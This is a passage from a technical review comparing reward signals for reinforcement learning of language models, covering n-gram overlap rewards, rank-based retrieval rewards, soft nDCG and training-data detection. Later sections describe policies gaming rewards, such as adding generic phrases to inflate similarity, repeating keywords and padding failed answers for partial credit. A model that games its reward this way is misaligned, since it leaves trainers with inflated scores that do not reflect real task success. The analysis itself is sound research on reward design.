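| Imitation, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

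Training with a random reward, a number between 0 and 1 drawn regardless of the text, barely changed the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse. The gains from BLEU therefore depended on what BLEU measured, which had been in doubt for translation.

BLEU came within 1.3 points of the reward model on Qwen2.5-7B, fell 2.4 points short on Qwen2.5-3B, and was slightly ahead on Llama. A fast implementation of BLEU takes 0.0008 seconds per answer, about a fiftieth of the reward model's time.

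With the same references and number of training steps, imitation scored 1.2 points higher than the BLEU reward on the larger Qwen model and 3.9 points higher on the smaller one. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between such different methods is entirely fair. Still, a trainer who has good references could train a model to imitate them, and these results give little reason to expect higher benchmark scores from a BLEU reward.

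#### Which prompts and references to use

Selecting difficult prompts mattered a great deal. With 1,000 training prompts, Qwen2.5-7B reached the following averages:

| Prompts, by the untrained model's BLEU score | Average |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 45.3 |
| Medium | 38.8 |
| Highest | 33.4 |
| Random | 40.7 |

Training on the prompts with the highest starting scores left the model slightly below its initial 34.3, and training on the 1,000 hardest prompts worked as well as training on the 5,000 hardest. A likely reason is that low BLEU scores often come from answers that miss the point entirely. In one example, the untrained model responded to a request for headlines with computer code. An answer that attempts the task will share far more phrases with the reference than one that doesn't. On easy prompts, all the rollouts attempt the task, so the differences in BLEU mostly reflect wording, and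 GRPO's normalisation gives those differences full weight.

Chang and colleagues kept the same 1,000 hardest prompts and varied the references. The original references, about half of which were human-written in the full pool, gave the best result at 45.3. Five references per prompt gave 44.2, single references from Claude gave 42.4, and Gemini's gave 34.6. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens over the pool, but the policy could write at most 512 during training, so on a typical prompt it could not avoid the brevity penalty.

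Replacing BLEU with BERTScore, computed against five references, gave 44.2. Averaging BLEU with the reward model gave 43.9, although this combination had matched human votes on finished answers better than either measure alone. A measure that matches human votes better is evidently not always a better training reward.

#### What people thought of the answers

Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers, each with one answer from Qwen2.5-7B trained on BLEU and one from Qwen2.5-7B trained on the reward model. They had not helped set up the task and did not know which model wrote which answer. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%.

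These figures count ties in BLEU's favour. The second annotator strictly preferred the reward model's answer in 47.5% of pairs, so if more than 5% of that annotator's pairs were ties, the reward model won more often than BLEU did. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The result is consistent with the two models being similar in quality, but also with a modest difference in either direction.

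The BLEU-trained model had a small advantage in factual accuracy, measured by an automatic system that extracted claims from the answers and checked them by web search. On questions about history, it scored 54.2, against 50.5 for the reward model and 51.4 for one pass of imitation. On a set of long factual answers, it scored 89.0, against 87.0 and 81.6 respectively. It was level with the reward model on questions about recent facts. BLEU and the reward model were also nearly equal on creative tasks, at 66.7 and 67.2, despite concern that a single reference would make creative writing worse.

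### When overlap made a good model worse

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, reached a less encouraging conclusion about overlap. They trained PrefBERT, a network with 150 million parameters, on about 19,000 rated examples to predict how a rater would score an answer from 1 to 5, given a reference. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on roughly 29,500 prompts, using ROUGE-L, BERTScore, PrefBERT or a conventional 3-billion-parameter reward model as the reward.

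GPT-4 scored the answers on the full test set from 1 to 5, and four of the authors scored answers to 150 prompts, 50 from each of three datasets, without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | GPT-4 | People, as reported | People, mean of the three datasets | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 3.27 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.20 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 3.18 | 180 |
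| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 3.55 | 258 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 2.52 | 710 |
| Imitation | 2.59 | 1.93 | 2.07 | 146 |

PrefBERT's reported overall human score of 3.36 can't be the average of its dataset scores, which are all at least 3.5. The fourth column therefore shows overall scores recalculated with equal weight for each dataset. By the reported scores, ROUGE-L and BERTScore slightly improved the model, and PrefBERT was only a little better. By the recalculated scores, the model was about as good after training with either overlap reward as before, and PrefBERT was clearly ahead. Scores given by GPT-4 suggest that the overlap rewards did some harm. The harm was larger for a starting model half the size, whose score from GPT-4 fell from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and to 2.47 with BERTScore.

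The ROUGE-L model often gave generic answers. When asked to categorise several AI technologies, for example, it defined them instead. Li and colleagues suspect that the training signal was too weak, noting that the average ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training. This small rise shows that the policy found little overlap to gain, but it doesn't by itself show that the signal was weak, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group.

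### Do the two results conflict?

The formulas can't explain the disagreement, because both teams trained on BERTScore. BERTScore matched the reward model in Chang and colleagues' experiments (44.2 to 44.1 on the same 1,000 prompts) but did not help in Li and colleagues' experiments.

A better explanation is the quality of the references relative to the policy's own outputs. Chang and colleagues started from models with little or no training in following instructions, so the references were usually better than what those models wrote. Li and colleagues started from a finished chat model, and many of their references were Reddit comments or the output of text-davinci-003, a much older OpenAI model. The imitation results support this explanation, since imitating the references improved all three of Chang and colleagues' models but severely damaged Li and colleagues' chat models. The overlap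 reward moved quality in the same direction as imitation in both papers, though less strongly in Li and colleagues'.

This suggests comparing some references with the policy's current answers before training. If the policy already writes better answers, a higher overlap score will often mean a worse answer. The evidence is indirect, since neither team trained the same model on good and bad references to test this. The teams also chose prompts differently. Chang and colleagues selected hard prompts and scored 4.6 points lower with a random sample, while Li and colleagues used ordinary samples of their datasets.

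Answer length and the choice of judge also matter. Language-model judges tend to rate long answers higher, which probably explains why GPT-4 judged favourably the 710-word answers that people disliked. Training on overlap measures keeps answers near the length of the references, which averaged 185 words in the data of Li and colleagues, so GPT-4 may have somewhat underrated the policies trained this way. In the other experiment, a bias towards length would have helped BLEU, because the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B wrote 686 tokens on average and the version trained on the reward model wrote 554.

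### Matching only the words that matter

Most of the words in a reference answer could be different without making the answer worse. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, therefore built a reward, called RLVRR, that ignores about 85% of the reference. Before training, a language model lists the key points that an answer must cover and picks out keywords for each point from the reference. During training, a program finds those keywords in the rollout and in the reference, keeping order and repetitions, and computes for each key point

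score = (length of the longest common subsequence of keywords) / (length of the longer keyword list)

The content reward is the average score over the key points. With three references per prompt, each key point is scored against the reference that fits it best. This is close to ROUGE-L on a filtered text, but it penalizes repetition more. If the reference has the keywords "eruption, ash, flights", a rollout that mentions them in that order scores 1. One that mentions "ash, eruption, flights" scores 0.67, and one that mentions "eruption, ash, flights, ash, ash, ash" scores 0.5.

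The other half of the total reward is for style. The language model writes short programs that check the rollout for features of the reference, such as its length and formatting, and the rollout earns points for passing them.

Jiang and colleagues compared this reward with several others on the same 10,000 prompts, with references from GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the average over five benchmarks for open-ended instructions. One benchmark uses a ten-point scale and hardly affects the average.

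| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| GRPO, random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Imitation | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| GRPO, reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| GRPO, RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

BLEU again did far better than a random reward, which confirms it provides a real signal. But it trailed the reward model by about 5 points and did worse than imitation. The prompts were sampled randomly, so part of the shortfall may come from not selecting hard prompts, which had helped BLEU a lot before.

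Removing parts of RLVRR helps to explain its lead. Without the style checks, the 3-billion-parameter model still scored 28.3, 4.5 points more than with BLEU, so keyword matching alone was a better reward than BLEU. With the style checks in place, the language model's keywords gave 31.1, while selecting 15% of the words at random after removing common ones gave 27.0. Using one reference instead of three lowered the score by only 0.4 points. The reward had to take the order of the keywords into account, because counting how many appeared gave 17.8, as the policy learned to write very long answers that included them all.

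The same method may reduce the weakness on mathematics. After training on 10,000 mathematics problems, the 3-billion-parameter model's average on six mathematics tests rose from 46.1 to 51.1 with RLVRR and to 51.9 with an exact check of the final answer. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Chang and colleagues note, earlier work had improved some Qwen models at mathematics even with random rewards, and Jiang and colleagues' model reached 49.8 without any mathematics problems in its RLVRR training.

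### When the reference's exact words are the goal

N-gram overlap is a substitute for quality in open-ended writing, but it measures much more directly whether a model has memorised a particular text. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) uses overlap to detect which texts a model saw in training. Most earlier methods only examine the probabilities that the model assigns to a text, or sample continuations from the model. Yin and colleagues train the model to reconstruct the text, on the theory that reinforcement learning mainly brings out what a model already contains.

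They split each candidate text into an opening and an ending, and give the model only the opening. GRPO then rewards continuations that resemble the true ending. Since an exact match would be far too rare, they use three graded measures of how much of the ending a continuation recovers:

- the share of the ending's distinct tokens that appear in the continuation;
- the length of the longest common subsequence, divided by the length of the ending;
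- the share of the ending's distinct n-grams that appear, counting only sequences of three or more tokens.

If the true ending were "police killed the gunman", the continuation "the gunman police killed" would score 1 on the first measure, 0.5 on the second and 0 on the third. The first and third measures count each token or sequence only once, so repeating it doesn't raise the score.

Rewarding similarity to the true ending alone could teach the model texts it had never seen. Yin and colleagues therefore compare each continuation with the true ending and several endings from other candidate texts, and use the highest similarity as the reward. The model gets the same reward for matching a wrong ending as for matching the right one, so it should move towards the right one mainly if it already has some memory of it.

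A refined version, ADRA+, also uses an initial estimate p, taken from the model's probabilities, that the text was in the training data:

reward = p · (best match among all endings) + (1 − p) · (best match among the wrong endings)

Suppose a continuation has a similarity of 0.5 to the true ending and at most 0.2 to any other ending. The reward is 0.44 if p is 0.8, but only 0.26 if p is 0.2. So the reward pushes the model harder to reconstruct texts that already look familiar.

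After training, the program samples new continuations and uses their similarity to the true ending as the detection score. The table gives the chance, in percent, that a text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it, so 50 is no better than guessing. The probability column shows the best of five existing methods.

| Candidate texts | Probability methods | Sampling without training | ADRA+ |
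|---|---|---|---|
| Book extracts | 63.3 | 73.6 | 78.4 |
| Wikipedia, with dates closely matched | 50.6 | 54.3 | 60.6 |
| Scientific papers | 71.1 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| AIME competition problems | 78.3 | 72.7 | 85.9 |
| Olympiad problems, split at random | 70.3 | 59.5 | 70.5 |

ADRA+ beat sampling without training in every row. Its highest scores, on scientific papers and AIME problems, could partly reflect differences between older and newer texts, because the unseen texts were newer than the seen ones. On Wikipedia and the Olympiad problems, where such differences are small or absent, the scores were much lower. On the Olympiad problems, ADRA+ only matched a method that compares the model with its own untrained predecessor, although ADRA+ does not need that second model.

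The simpler version without p scored close to perfect in another test, on a model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The score is 98.4 in the paper's table and 97.0 in its text. The unseen texts in this test were another model's answers to the same questions, so recognising DeepSeek's style might have been enough to score this well.

Training did not make the models recite whole texts. For seen AIME problems, the average share of matching n-grams rose from 5.7% to 11.9%, and for book extracts it rose from 1.5% to 2.4%. On Wikipedia it fell from 7.6% to 6.0%, even though detection improved. Detection only requires seen texts to score higher than unseen ones, so it can work with poor reconstructions.

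Yin and colleagues also compared word overlap with rewards based on meaning, using AIME problems and no wrong endings. Detection reached 81.3 with overlap, 78.8 with a language-model judge, 76.9 with embedding similarity and 74.8 without training. They attribute the difference to reward hacking, which they consider more likely with judges and embeddings. Judges and embeddings may also do worse because they give credit for good paraphrases, which a model can write without having seen the original. Giving credit for paraphrases is an advantage in open-ended writing.

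## Should a retrieval task reward the score, the rank or only first place?

Overlap with a reference text is a proxy for quality, but in a retrieval task a program can directly observe where the target document ranks. A trainer still has to choose whether to reward the target's score alone, its rank among the competing documents, or only whether that rank passes a cutoff such as first place.

### The volcano queries under each reward

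The table applies these choices to the four queries scored earlier against a collection of three documents. The linear rank reward falls in equal steps from 1 for first place to −1 for last. Soft nDCG treats the search engine's scores as slightly uncertain. The formulas for both are below.

| Query | BM25 of target | Linear rank | nDCG | Soft nDCG | hit@1 | hit@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.446 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
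| Generic | 0.441 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0 | 1 |
| Repetitive | 0.855 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0 | 1 |
| Discriminating | 0.659 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |

Only the BM25 score gives the highest reward to a query that fails to retrieve the target first. Linear rank, nDCG and hit@1 each take only two values in this group, so GRPO would compute the same advantages from all three. Soft nDCG also separates the generic query from the repetitive one. With hit@2, all four queries succeed, so the group produces no gradient.

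### Why a higher score can mean a worse rank

*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in image search. Its search engine uses CLIP, a network that embeds images and text in a shared space, and ranks images by cosine similarity to the query. CLIP does badly on queries unlike the captions it learned from, such as Chinese sentences or whole Wikipedia passages, so a language model with 3 billion parameters rewrites each query. GRPO trains this model on groups of eight rewrites, while CLIP stays fixed.

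To see what goes wrong with similarity as a reward, split each image's embedding into two parts:

z = μ + z̃

Here μ is the average embedding of the whole collection, and z̃ is whatever distinguishes this image from the average. The similarity between a query embedding q and the image is then

q · z = q · μ + q · z̃

A rewrite can raise this sum by moving q towards μ, which adds the same amount to the similarity of every image. But the target outranks a competitor only if

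q · z̃(target) − q · z̃(competitor) > 0

and μ has dropped out, because both images contain it. A reward based on rank gives no credit for similarity that all the images share.

The algebra explains why similarity can rise without improving the rank, but not why the rank should get worse. The rank probably gets worse because the query embedding has a fixed length, so moving it towards the average shrinks the part that is specific to the target. Suppose the shared part adds 0.15 to every image's similarity, while the specific part adds 0.10 for the target and 0.06 for a competitor. The target's similarity is then 0.25 and the competitor's is 0.21. If generic words raise the shared part to 0.22 and reduce the target's specific part to 0.05, while the competitor's stays at 0.06, the target's similarity rises to 0.27 but the competitor's rises to 0.28.

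Something like this happened in training on Flickr30k-CN, a set of photographs with Chinese captions. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded a model for similarity, its queries became more similar to the target image, but its Recall@1, the share of queries that rank the right image first, fell steadily. The model had learned to add phrases such as "real-world environment" and "atmosphere and mood", which suit almost any photograph. With a rank reward, recall kept improving. Zhang and colleagues call the failure score inflation. They show learning curves for only one dataset, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its usual size.

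BM25 would give little reward for generic phrases, because common words have a low IDF, but it would reward repetition. In Lucene, writing "volcano erupted" three times instead of once triples the target's score from 0.659 to 1.977 and the competitor's from 0.294 to 0.882, and the ranking stays the same. Subtracting the best competitor's score from the target's wouldn't solve this, because the difference also triples, from 0.365 to 1.095. Zhang and colleagues trained only on cosine similarity, so the case against a raw BM25 reward is based on the formula and an analogy with their result.

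### Turning a rank into a number

The reward that Zhang and colleagues propose depends on the target's rank r among N images:

R = 1 − 2 · (r − 1) / (N − 1)

They add 1 for a correctly formatted rewrite and give a badly formatted one −1 without running the search. When all the rewrites are well formatted, GRPO's normalisation cancels the constants in the formula, so the advantages are the same as if the reward were −r.

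Every place therefore counts equally, whether it separates first from second or 801st from 802nd. Zhang and colleagues see this as a strength, since any change in rank changes the reward. The drawback is that one very bad rewrite can drown out the differences among good ones. Suppose four rewrites put the target at ranks 1, 2, 5 and 200. Their advantages under six rank rewards would be:

| Reward | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 5 | Rank 200 |
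|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rank | +0.60 | +0.59 | +0.55 | −1.73 |
| Piecewise linear (see below) | +0.80 | +0.66 | +0.24 | −1.70 |
| nDCG@10 | +1.36 | +0.35 | −0.32 | −1.39 |
| nDCG@3000 | +1.44 | +0.29 | −0.47 | −1.27 |
| Reciprocal rank | +1.53 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −1.12 |
| hit@1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

With the linear reward, this group mostly trains the model to avoid the rewrite that ranked 200th, and first place is worth hardly more than fifth. hit@1 has the opposite fault, because it gives the rewrite in second place the same reward as the one in 200th. Reciprocal rank and nDCG fall between the two. The linear reward, reciprocal rank and nDCG are all "graded rank rewards", but they would push the model in noticeably different directions.

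Zhang and colleagues also argue that ranks are more stable than similarities under GRPO's division. This is partly right, because a tiny change in similarity that moves the target past no other image leaves the ranks exactly tied. But the division also magnifies small differences in rank. In a group of two, ranks 300 and 301 give the same advantages as ranks 1 and 300.

The linear reward worked well. Averaged over the search tasks, training raised Recall@1 by 4.5 to 5.7 points and Recall@10 by 4.9 to 6.6 points, depending on the version of CLIP. On Wikipedia passages, with the mid-sized version, Recall@1 rose from 34.3% to 43.7%, and the average rewrite shrank from 91 words to 45. Brevity alone doesn't explain the gain, because telling the untrained model to be brief cut its rewrites to 36 words but gave a Recall@1 of only 34.8%.

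Small groups were nearly as good as large ones. On Flickr30k-CN, Recall@1 was 57.1% with two rewrites per query and 58.0% with eight. A binary reward would probably suffer more from such small groups, since both rewrites in a pair would get the same reward at least half the time. All these gains are relative to an untrained rewriter, so they can't show whether a linear reward is better than reciprocal rank or hit@1.

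#### Giving the top of the list more weight

ConvSearch-R1, an earlier system that rewrites questions asked in the middle of a conversation, uses a reward with two slopes. Wen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When should I search more*, build on it. Their mapping from rank to reward works out as

Φ(r) = 2 − (r − 1) / 9, for ranks 1 to 10

Φ(r) = (100 − r) / 90, for ranks 11 to 100

and 0 beyond that. Gaining one place is worth 0.111 inside the top ten and 0.011 below it. The model thus gets a signal from rank 80 but has ten times as much reason to care about each place near the top. First place still has no special status, because moving up from second is worth exactly as much as moving up from tenth to ninth. If several documents are relevant, Wen and colleagues add up their values, with a discount that grows for each further document.

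On TopiOCQA, a set of conversational questions, their system placed the right passage in the top ten for 62.6% of questions with BM25, compared with 60.8% for a model trained on a sparse reward. With a neural retriever, the figures were 65.6% and 62.1%. Their system also splits complex questions into several searches, merges the results and is trained in two stages, so the reward may account for only part of these small gains.

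#### Training with a deeper cutoff than the test

DeepRetrieval (Jiang et al.) bases the reward on each task's metric: recall for literature searches, the rank of the first passage containing the answer for question answering, and nDCG for standard search benchmarks. On those benchmarks, Jiang and colleagues tested with a cutoff of 10 but trained with a cutoff of 3,000 to reduce the risk of zero rewards. If the only relevant document is at rank 11, nDCG@10 is 0 but nDCG@3000 is 0.28. At rank 200, nDCG@3000 is still 0.13, so a query that moves the document there from outside the top 3,000 gets some credit.

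This seems most useful where success is rare at the start. In the PubMed searches, training raised recall from 6.59% to 65.07%. On Natural Questions, it raised the share of questions with an answer ranked first from 25.0% to 35.5%. Jiang and colleagues changed the metric from task to task, so we can't tell from their results which metric is best for any one task. They also trained with PPO, where equal rewards for one prompt don't automatically cancel as they do in GRPO.

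### Between score and rank

A rank reward gives a near miss and a bad miss the same value if both result in the same rank. In *QUESTER*, Satouf, Zong and colleagues (2025) wanted a reward that responds to any change in the query, even one that leaves the order of the results unchanged. Their model, Qwen3-4B, turns a question into a list of keywords for BM25.

Their solution comes from an older method called SoftRank, which treats each document's score as the centre of a bell curve and not as an exact number. The order of two documents is then a matter of probability. Document i comes ahead of document j with probability

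p(i before j) = σ( (s(i) − s(j)) / ν ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

and s(i) is the BM25 score of document i. The width ν is a setting that the trainer chooses. The reward, soft nDCG, is the average nDCG over all the orders that could result, weighted by their probability.

With a width close to 0, even a tiny lead is certain to hold, and soft nDCG equals ordinary nDCG. A larger width gives partial credit for narrowing a gap. Here are the volcano queries at three widths, treating the comparisons with the two other documents as independent:

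| Query | ν = 0.01 | ν = 0.1 | ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Generic | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Repetitive | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Discriminating | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 |

At the middle width, the generic query scores higher than the repetitive one because it came closer to first place. At the largest width, the repetitive query scores higher because it benefits from beating the ferry document by a wide margin, even though that document was never likely to outrank the target. As ν grows, the reward increasingly measures the target's average lead over all the other documents. Unlike the raw score, it still depends on the competitors' scores, but it too becomes insensitive to which document ranks first.

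Satouf and colleagues trained with GRPO on 96,000 questions from MS MARCO and tested on 15 search benchmarks. They also compared MS MARCO's relevance labels with labels from a cross-encoder, a slower network that processes the question and passage together and scores how well they match. MS MARCO often marks only one passage per question as relevant, although others may answer it just as well. If none of the ten sampled queries finds the marked passage, they all get zero reward.

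| Training reward | Relevance labels | Average nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None, original query | – | 40.2 |
| None, untrained model's keywords | – | 33.9 |
| nDCG | MS MARCO | 44.3 |
| Soft nDCG, ν = 0.5 | MS MARCO | 44.2 |
| nDCG | Cross-encoder | 45.1 |
| Soft nDCG, ν = 0.5 | Cross-encoder | 45.5 |
| Soft nDCG, ν = 0.05 | Cross-encoder | 43.9 |
| Soft nDCG, ν = 1 | Cross-encoder | 43.7 |

Every version improved greatly on the untrained model. Softening the ranks made almost no difference, with a gain of 0.4 points under one set of labels and a loss of 0.1 under the other. A width as small as ν = 0.05 should behave much like ordinary nDCG, yet it scored 1.2 points lower. The simplest explanation is that scores vary by about a point between runs for reasons unrelated to the reward. If so, the table can't establish an advantage for ν = 0.5.

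Satouf and colleagues suggest that ν = 1 did poorly because it shrinks the differences between queries and so weakens the signal. But they standardise rewards within each group, which restores their size. If the effect is real, a more likely cause is that a wide setting rewards the average lead.

Better labels seem to have helped more, with gains of 0.8 points for ordinary nDCG and 1.3 for the soft version, though these are also close to the unexplained variation. The gains suggest that choosing which documents count as relevant deserves at least as much attention as the formula that turns their ranks into a reward.

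Jiang and colleagues report that training DeepRetrieval raised nDCG@10 from 44.2 to 66.4 on FEVER, a fact-checking set, and from 14.7 to 34.0 on NFCorpus, a medical one. In this table, Satouf and colleagues get 65.1 and 32.2 on the same benchmarks from BM25 with the original queries. Unless the two teams used different test questions, most of DeepRetrieval's apparent gain on these sets comes from a weak starting point.

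Rank-based rewards do not stop a model from repeating words. In one of Satouf and colleagues' examples, the model expanded the query "veggie chicken" into a list containing "chicken" 12 times, "vegetable" 6 times and "recipe" 4 times, although the prompt asked for unique keywords. In Lucene, repeating a word gives it more weight. With a rank reward, this helps only if the new weights move relevant documents up. Soft nDCG also rewards repetition directly, though only slightly, because repeating a successful query widens the relevant document's score lead relative to a fixed ν. At ν = 0.1, tripling "volcano erupted" would raise the reward from 0.990 to 1.000.

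### When the model rewrites the documents

Uzan, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning*, compared similarity and rank with the roles reversed. Their policy rewrites a document so that a fixed search engine will find it more easily. For each document the policy writes several versions. A program inserts each one into the collection in place of the current version, leaves all the other documents alone, and searches again. The reward is

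R = average change in nDCG@5 on the document's own queries + average change in nDCG@5 on negative queries

Negative queries are queries the document isn't relevant to. If a new version of the document ranks higher for them, it pushes relevant documents down and loses reward. The second term therefore discourages documents that match everything, the counterpart of queries that match everything. Rewarding the change in value rather than the final value makes no difference to GRPO, because all versions of a document have the same starting value.

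In one example, the policy added explanatory comments to a short program and changed "while b" to "while b != 0". The document's similarity to its query rose from 52.9 to 59.7, which moved the document from second place to first and raised nDCG@5 from 0.63 to 1. Many other rewrites would have changed the similarity without changing any ranks. Uzan and colleagues therefore call their reward sparse, although it is graded, and describe similarity as the dense alternative.

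They tested both on three code-search datasets with one of OpenAI's embedding models as the search engine. Rewriting by the untrained model gave an average nDCG@5 of 75.1, and training gave:

| Reward | Own queries only | Own and negative queries |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| Change in nDCG@5 | 76.0 | 77.3 |

The sparser rank reward did best, beating the similarity reward by 0.9 points, but only with negative queries. Without them, the two were level. The choice of negative queries made a larger difference than the choice of reward, since replacing the five most confusable ones with five random ones lowered the rank reward's result from 77.3 to 76.1. These results are modest evidence that rank is a better reward than similarity, and better evidence that frequent ties did not ruin the rank reward.

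Similarity training did no visible harm here, whereas in image search it made the model worse than its generic phrases alone would suggest. Training length may be part of the reason, since a policy may need time to learn which words inflate the score. Zhang and colleagues trained for 1,500 to 2,500 steps. Uzan and colleagues describe a budget of 150 steps for one of their datasets and used a reduced budget for this comparison.

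With the full budget, the rank reward worked for very different search engines. Averaged over code and scanned documents, nDCG@5 with BM25 was 14.7 for the original documents, 35.5 after rewriting by the untrained model and 39.1 after training. With the OpenAI model it was 58.4, 64.2 and 67.9. BM25 gained most from rewriting before any training, presumably because a description in ordinary language gives it words to match. The training gains were partly specific to the engine that supplied the ranks. Rewrites trained for a small Qwen retriever improved results by 1.4 points on a larger Qwen model but lowered them by 1.1 on the small OpenAI model.

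### What a top-k cutoff leaves out

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, measured how often different rewards leave GRPO without a gradient. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite questions from Natural Questions, in groups of eight. One reward was binary, paying 1 if a passage containing the answer came in the top k. Another was DeepRetrieval's reward for literature searches, which rises in steps with recall. Their own graded reward multiplies three terms:

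R = g · faithfulness · form

g = min( 1, Σ 1 / log₂(r + 1) / 2.13 ), summed over the passages in the top k that contain the answer

The sum would be 2.13 if such passages filled the first three places. Faithfulness ranges from 0.4 to 1, depending on how many of the question's words and names the rewrite keeps. Form ranges from 0.5 to 1 and is lower for chatter or malformed text.

Before training, they scored groups of rewrites from the untrained model with each reward and counted the groups whose rewards differed. The table gives these shares, followed by the percentage of test questions with an answer in the top three and the top ten after training:

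| Reward | Usable groups | Top three | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, original question | – | 71.91 | 83.32 |
| None, untrained rewriter | – | 67.90 | 80.60 |
| Binary top-k | 6.5% | 67.96 | 80.82 |
| DeepRetrieval's reward | 17.5% | 68.54 | 80.95 |
| Graded retrieval reward | 41.4% | 71.94 | 81.96 |
| Graded reward plus expert rubric | 44–45% | 73.6–74.0 | 83.9 |

The model learned almost nothing from the binary reward, which is unsurprising with so few usable groups. The graded reward improved the top-three result by 4 points, but that only brought the rewriter almost exactly level with copying the original question unchanged, and its top-ten result was still worse.

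#### Most of the silent groups were successes

In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, about four in five of the silent groups, where all eight rewrites received the same reward, were silent because the question was too easy for this reward. All eight rewrites failed in 18.34% of groups. If 6.5% of groups were mixed, every rewrite must have succeeded in the remaining 75%. Bansal and colleagues instead attribute the problem to near misses that a binary reward ignores.

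This calculation assumes that both figures use the same cutoff, but the paper describes the binary cutoff as the top three in one place and the top ten in another. The figures fit the top ten better. A mixed group contains between one and seven failures, so the two figures together imply that 19% to 24% of rewrites failed. The untrained rewriter missed the top ten for 19.4% of test questions and the top three for 32.1%.

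If the cutoff was ten, the graded reward can't have made any of the all-failure groups usable. A rewrite that retrieves no answer in the top ten has g = 0, so its reward is 0 whatever the other terms are. All the additional usable groups must then have come from questions on which every rewrite already succeeded. In those groups, rewrites could differ in how high the answer ranked, how many passages contained it, and how many of the question's words they kept. Only the answer's rank is closely related to getting the best passage to the top.

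The formula for g also suits a cutoff of three better than one of ten. A single answer in first place earns 0.47, while with a cutoff of ten, answers in every place from fourth to tenth would earn the full 1 even if there were none in the top three. This may help explain why the model trained with a cutoff of ten found an answer in the top three for only 68.98% of questions, about 3 percentage points lower than the model trained with a cutoff of three.

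The comparison with the binary reward is also imperfect. In the graded runs, the program replaced zero-variance groups with new ones, as in DAPO. Bansal and colleagues switched this off for the binary run to show the stall that replacement would hide. Some of the 4-point difference could therefore come from the replacement.

For the expert rubric, specialists graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. A language model then scored every rewrite in training on four criteria drawn from those explanations: whether it kept the question's meaning, named the key entities, was specific and was well formed. Giving this score 15% to 45% of the total weight raised the share of usable groups by only about 3 points, but it raised top-three retrieval by about 2 points, enough to beat the original question. Evidently, both what the reward measured and how often it varied mattered.

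#### Would first place have been a better cutoff?

hit@1 is the strictest of the binary rewards, so it looks like the sparsest. On an easy task it may be the opposite. Bansal and colleagues report both the share of questions with an answer in the top three (67.90%) and the average reciprocal rank over those places (0.5876) for the untrained rewriter. Together these imply that an answer came first for between 50% and 54% of questions. A success rate near one half leaves much more room for groups that contain both successes and failures than the 81% success rate of a top-ten reward.

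That doesn't guarantee more usable groups, because the eight rewrites of a question may nearly always succeed or fail together, and the binary result suggests they often did. Bansal and colleagues did not train on hit@1. A trainer could check this before choosing, as they did for their own rewards, by sampling one batch of groups from the untrained model and counting how many contain both successes and failures at each cutoff.

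## How is each reward gamed, and is a binary reward safe?

A policy games its reward when it raises the score without getting better at the task the score is meant to measure. Partial credit usually makes this easier, because a text can fail the task and still receive some reward. A binary reward gives no partial credit, but a text can still pass the test without doing what the trainer wanted.

### Why partial credit can mislead a policy

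A policy can game a reward only if some texts score well but fail the task, and the policy reaches those texts more easily than texts that succeed. Suppose a policy writes three kinds of text. The "push" on each kind in the table is its share of the rollouts times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If the policy has one parameter for each kind, the push is the exact gradient for that parameter.

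| Kind of text | Share of rollouts | Graded reward | Push | Binary reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1% | 1.0 | +0.006 | 1 | +0.010 |
| Padded failure | 30% | 0.6 | +0.061 | 0 | −0.003 |
| Plain failure | 69% | 0.3 | −0.067 | 0 | −0.007 |

Under the graded reward, a successful text has a larger advantage than a padded one. But padded texts are thirty times as common, so the total push towards padding is ten times the push towards success. Once padding dominates, the average reward approaches 0.6 and only successful texts score above it. The policy can still recover in principle, but by then it may hardly ever write a successful text.

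The binary reward never favours padding here, though with successes this rare most groups would produce no gradient.

Models gamed the reward with generic phrases in the GRAPE image searches, and probably with incomplete sets of columns in the ACE-SQL database experiment. Other measures can be gamed in other ways.

### Recall rewards longer answers

A policy can raise its recall reward by writing more, because extra material never lowers recall. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, where they trained models to critique two answers from other models to the same request and name the better one. The training data included critiques written by people, so they could reward the model for making the same points. A separate language model listed the points in the human and model critiques and counted the matches, so the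 wording didn't have to agree.

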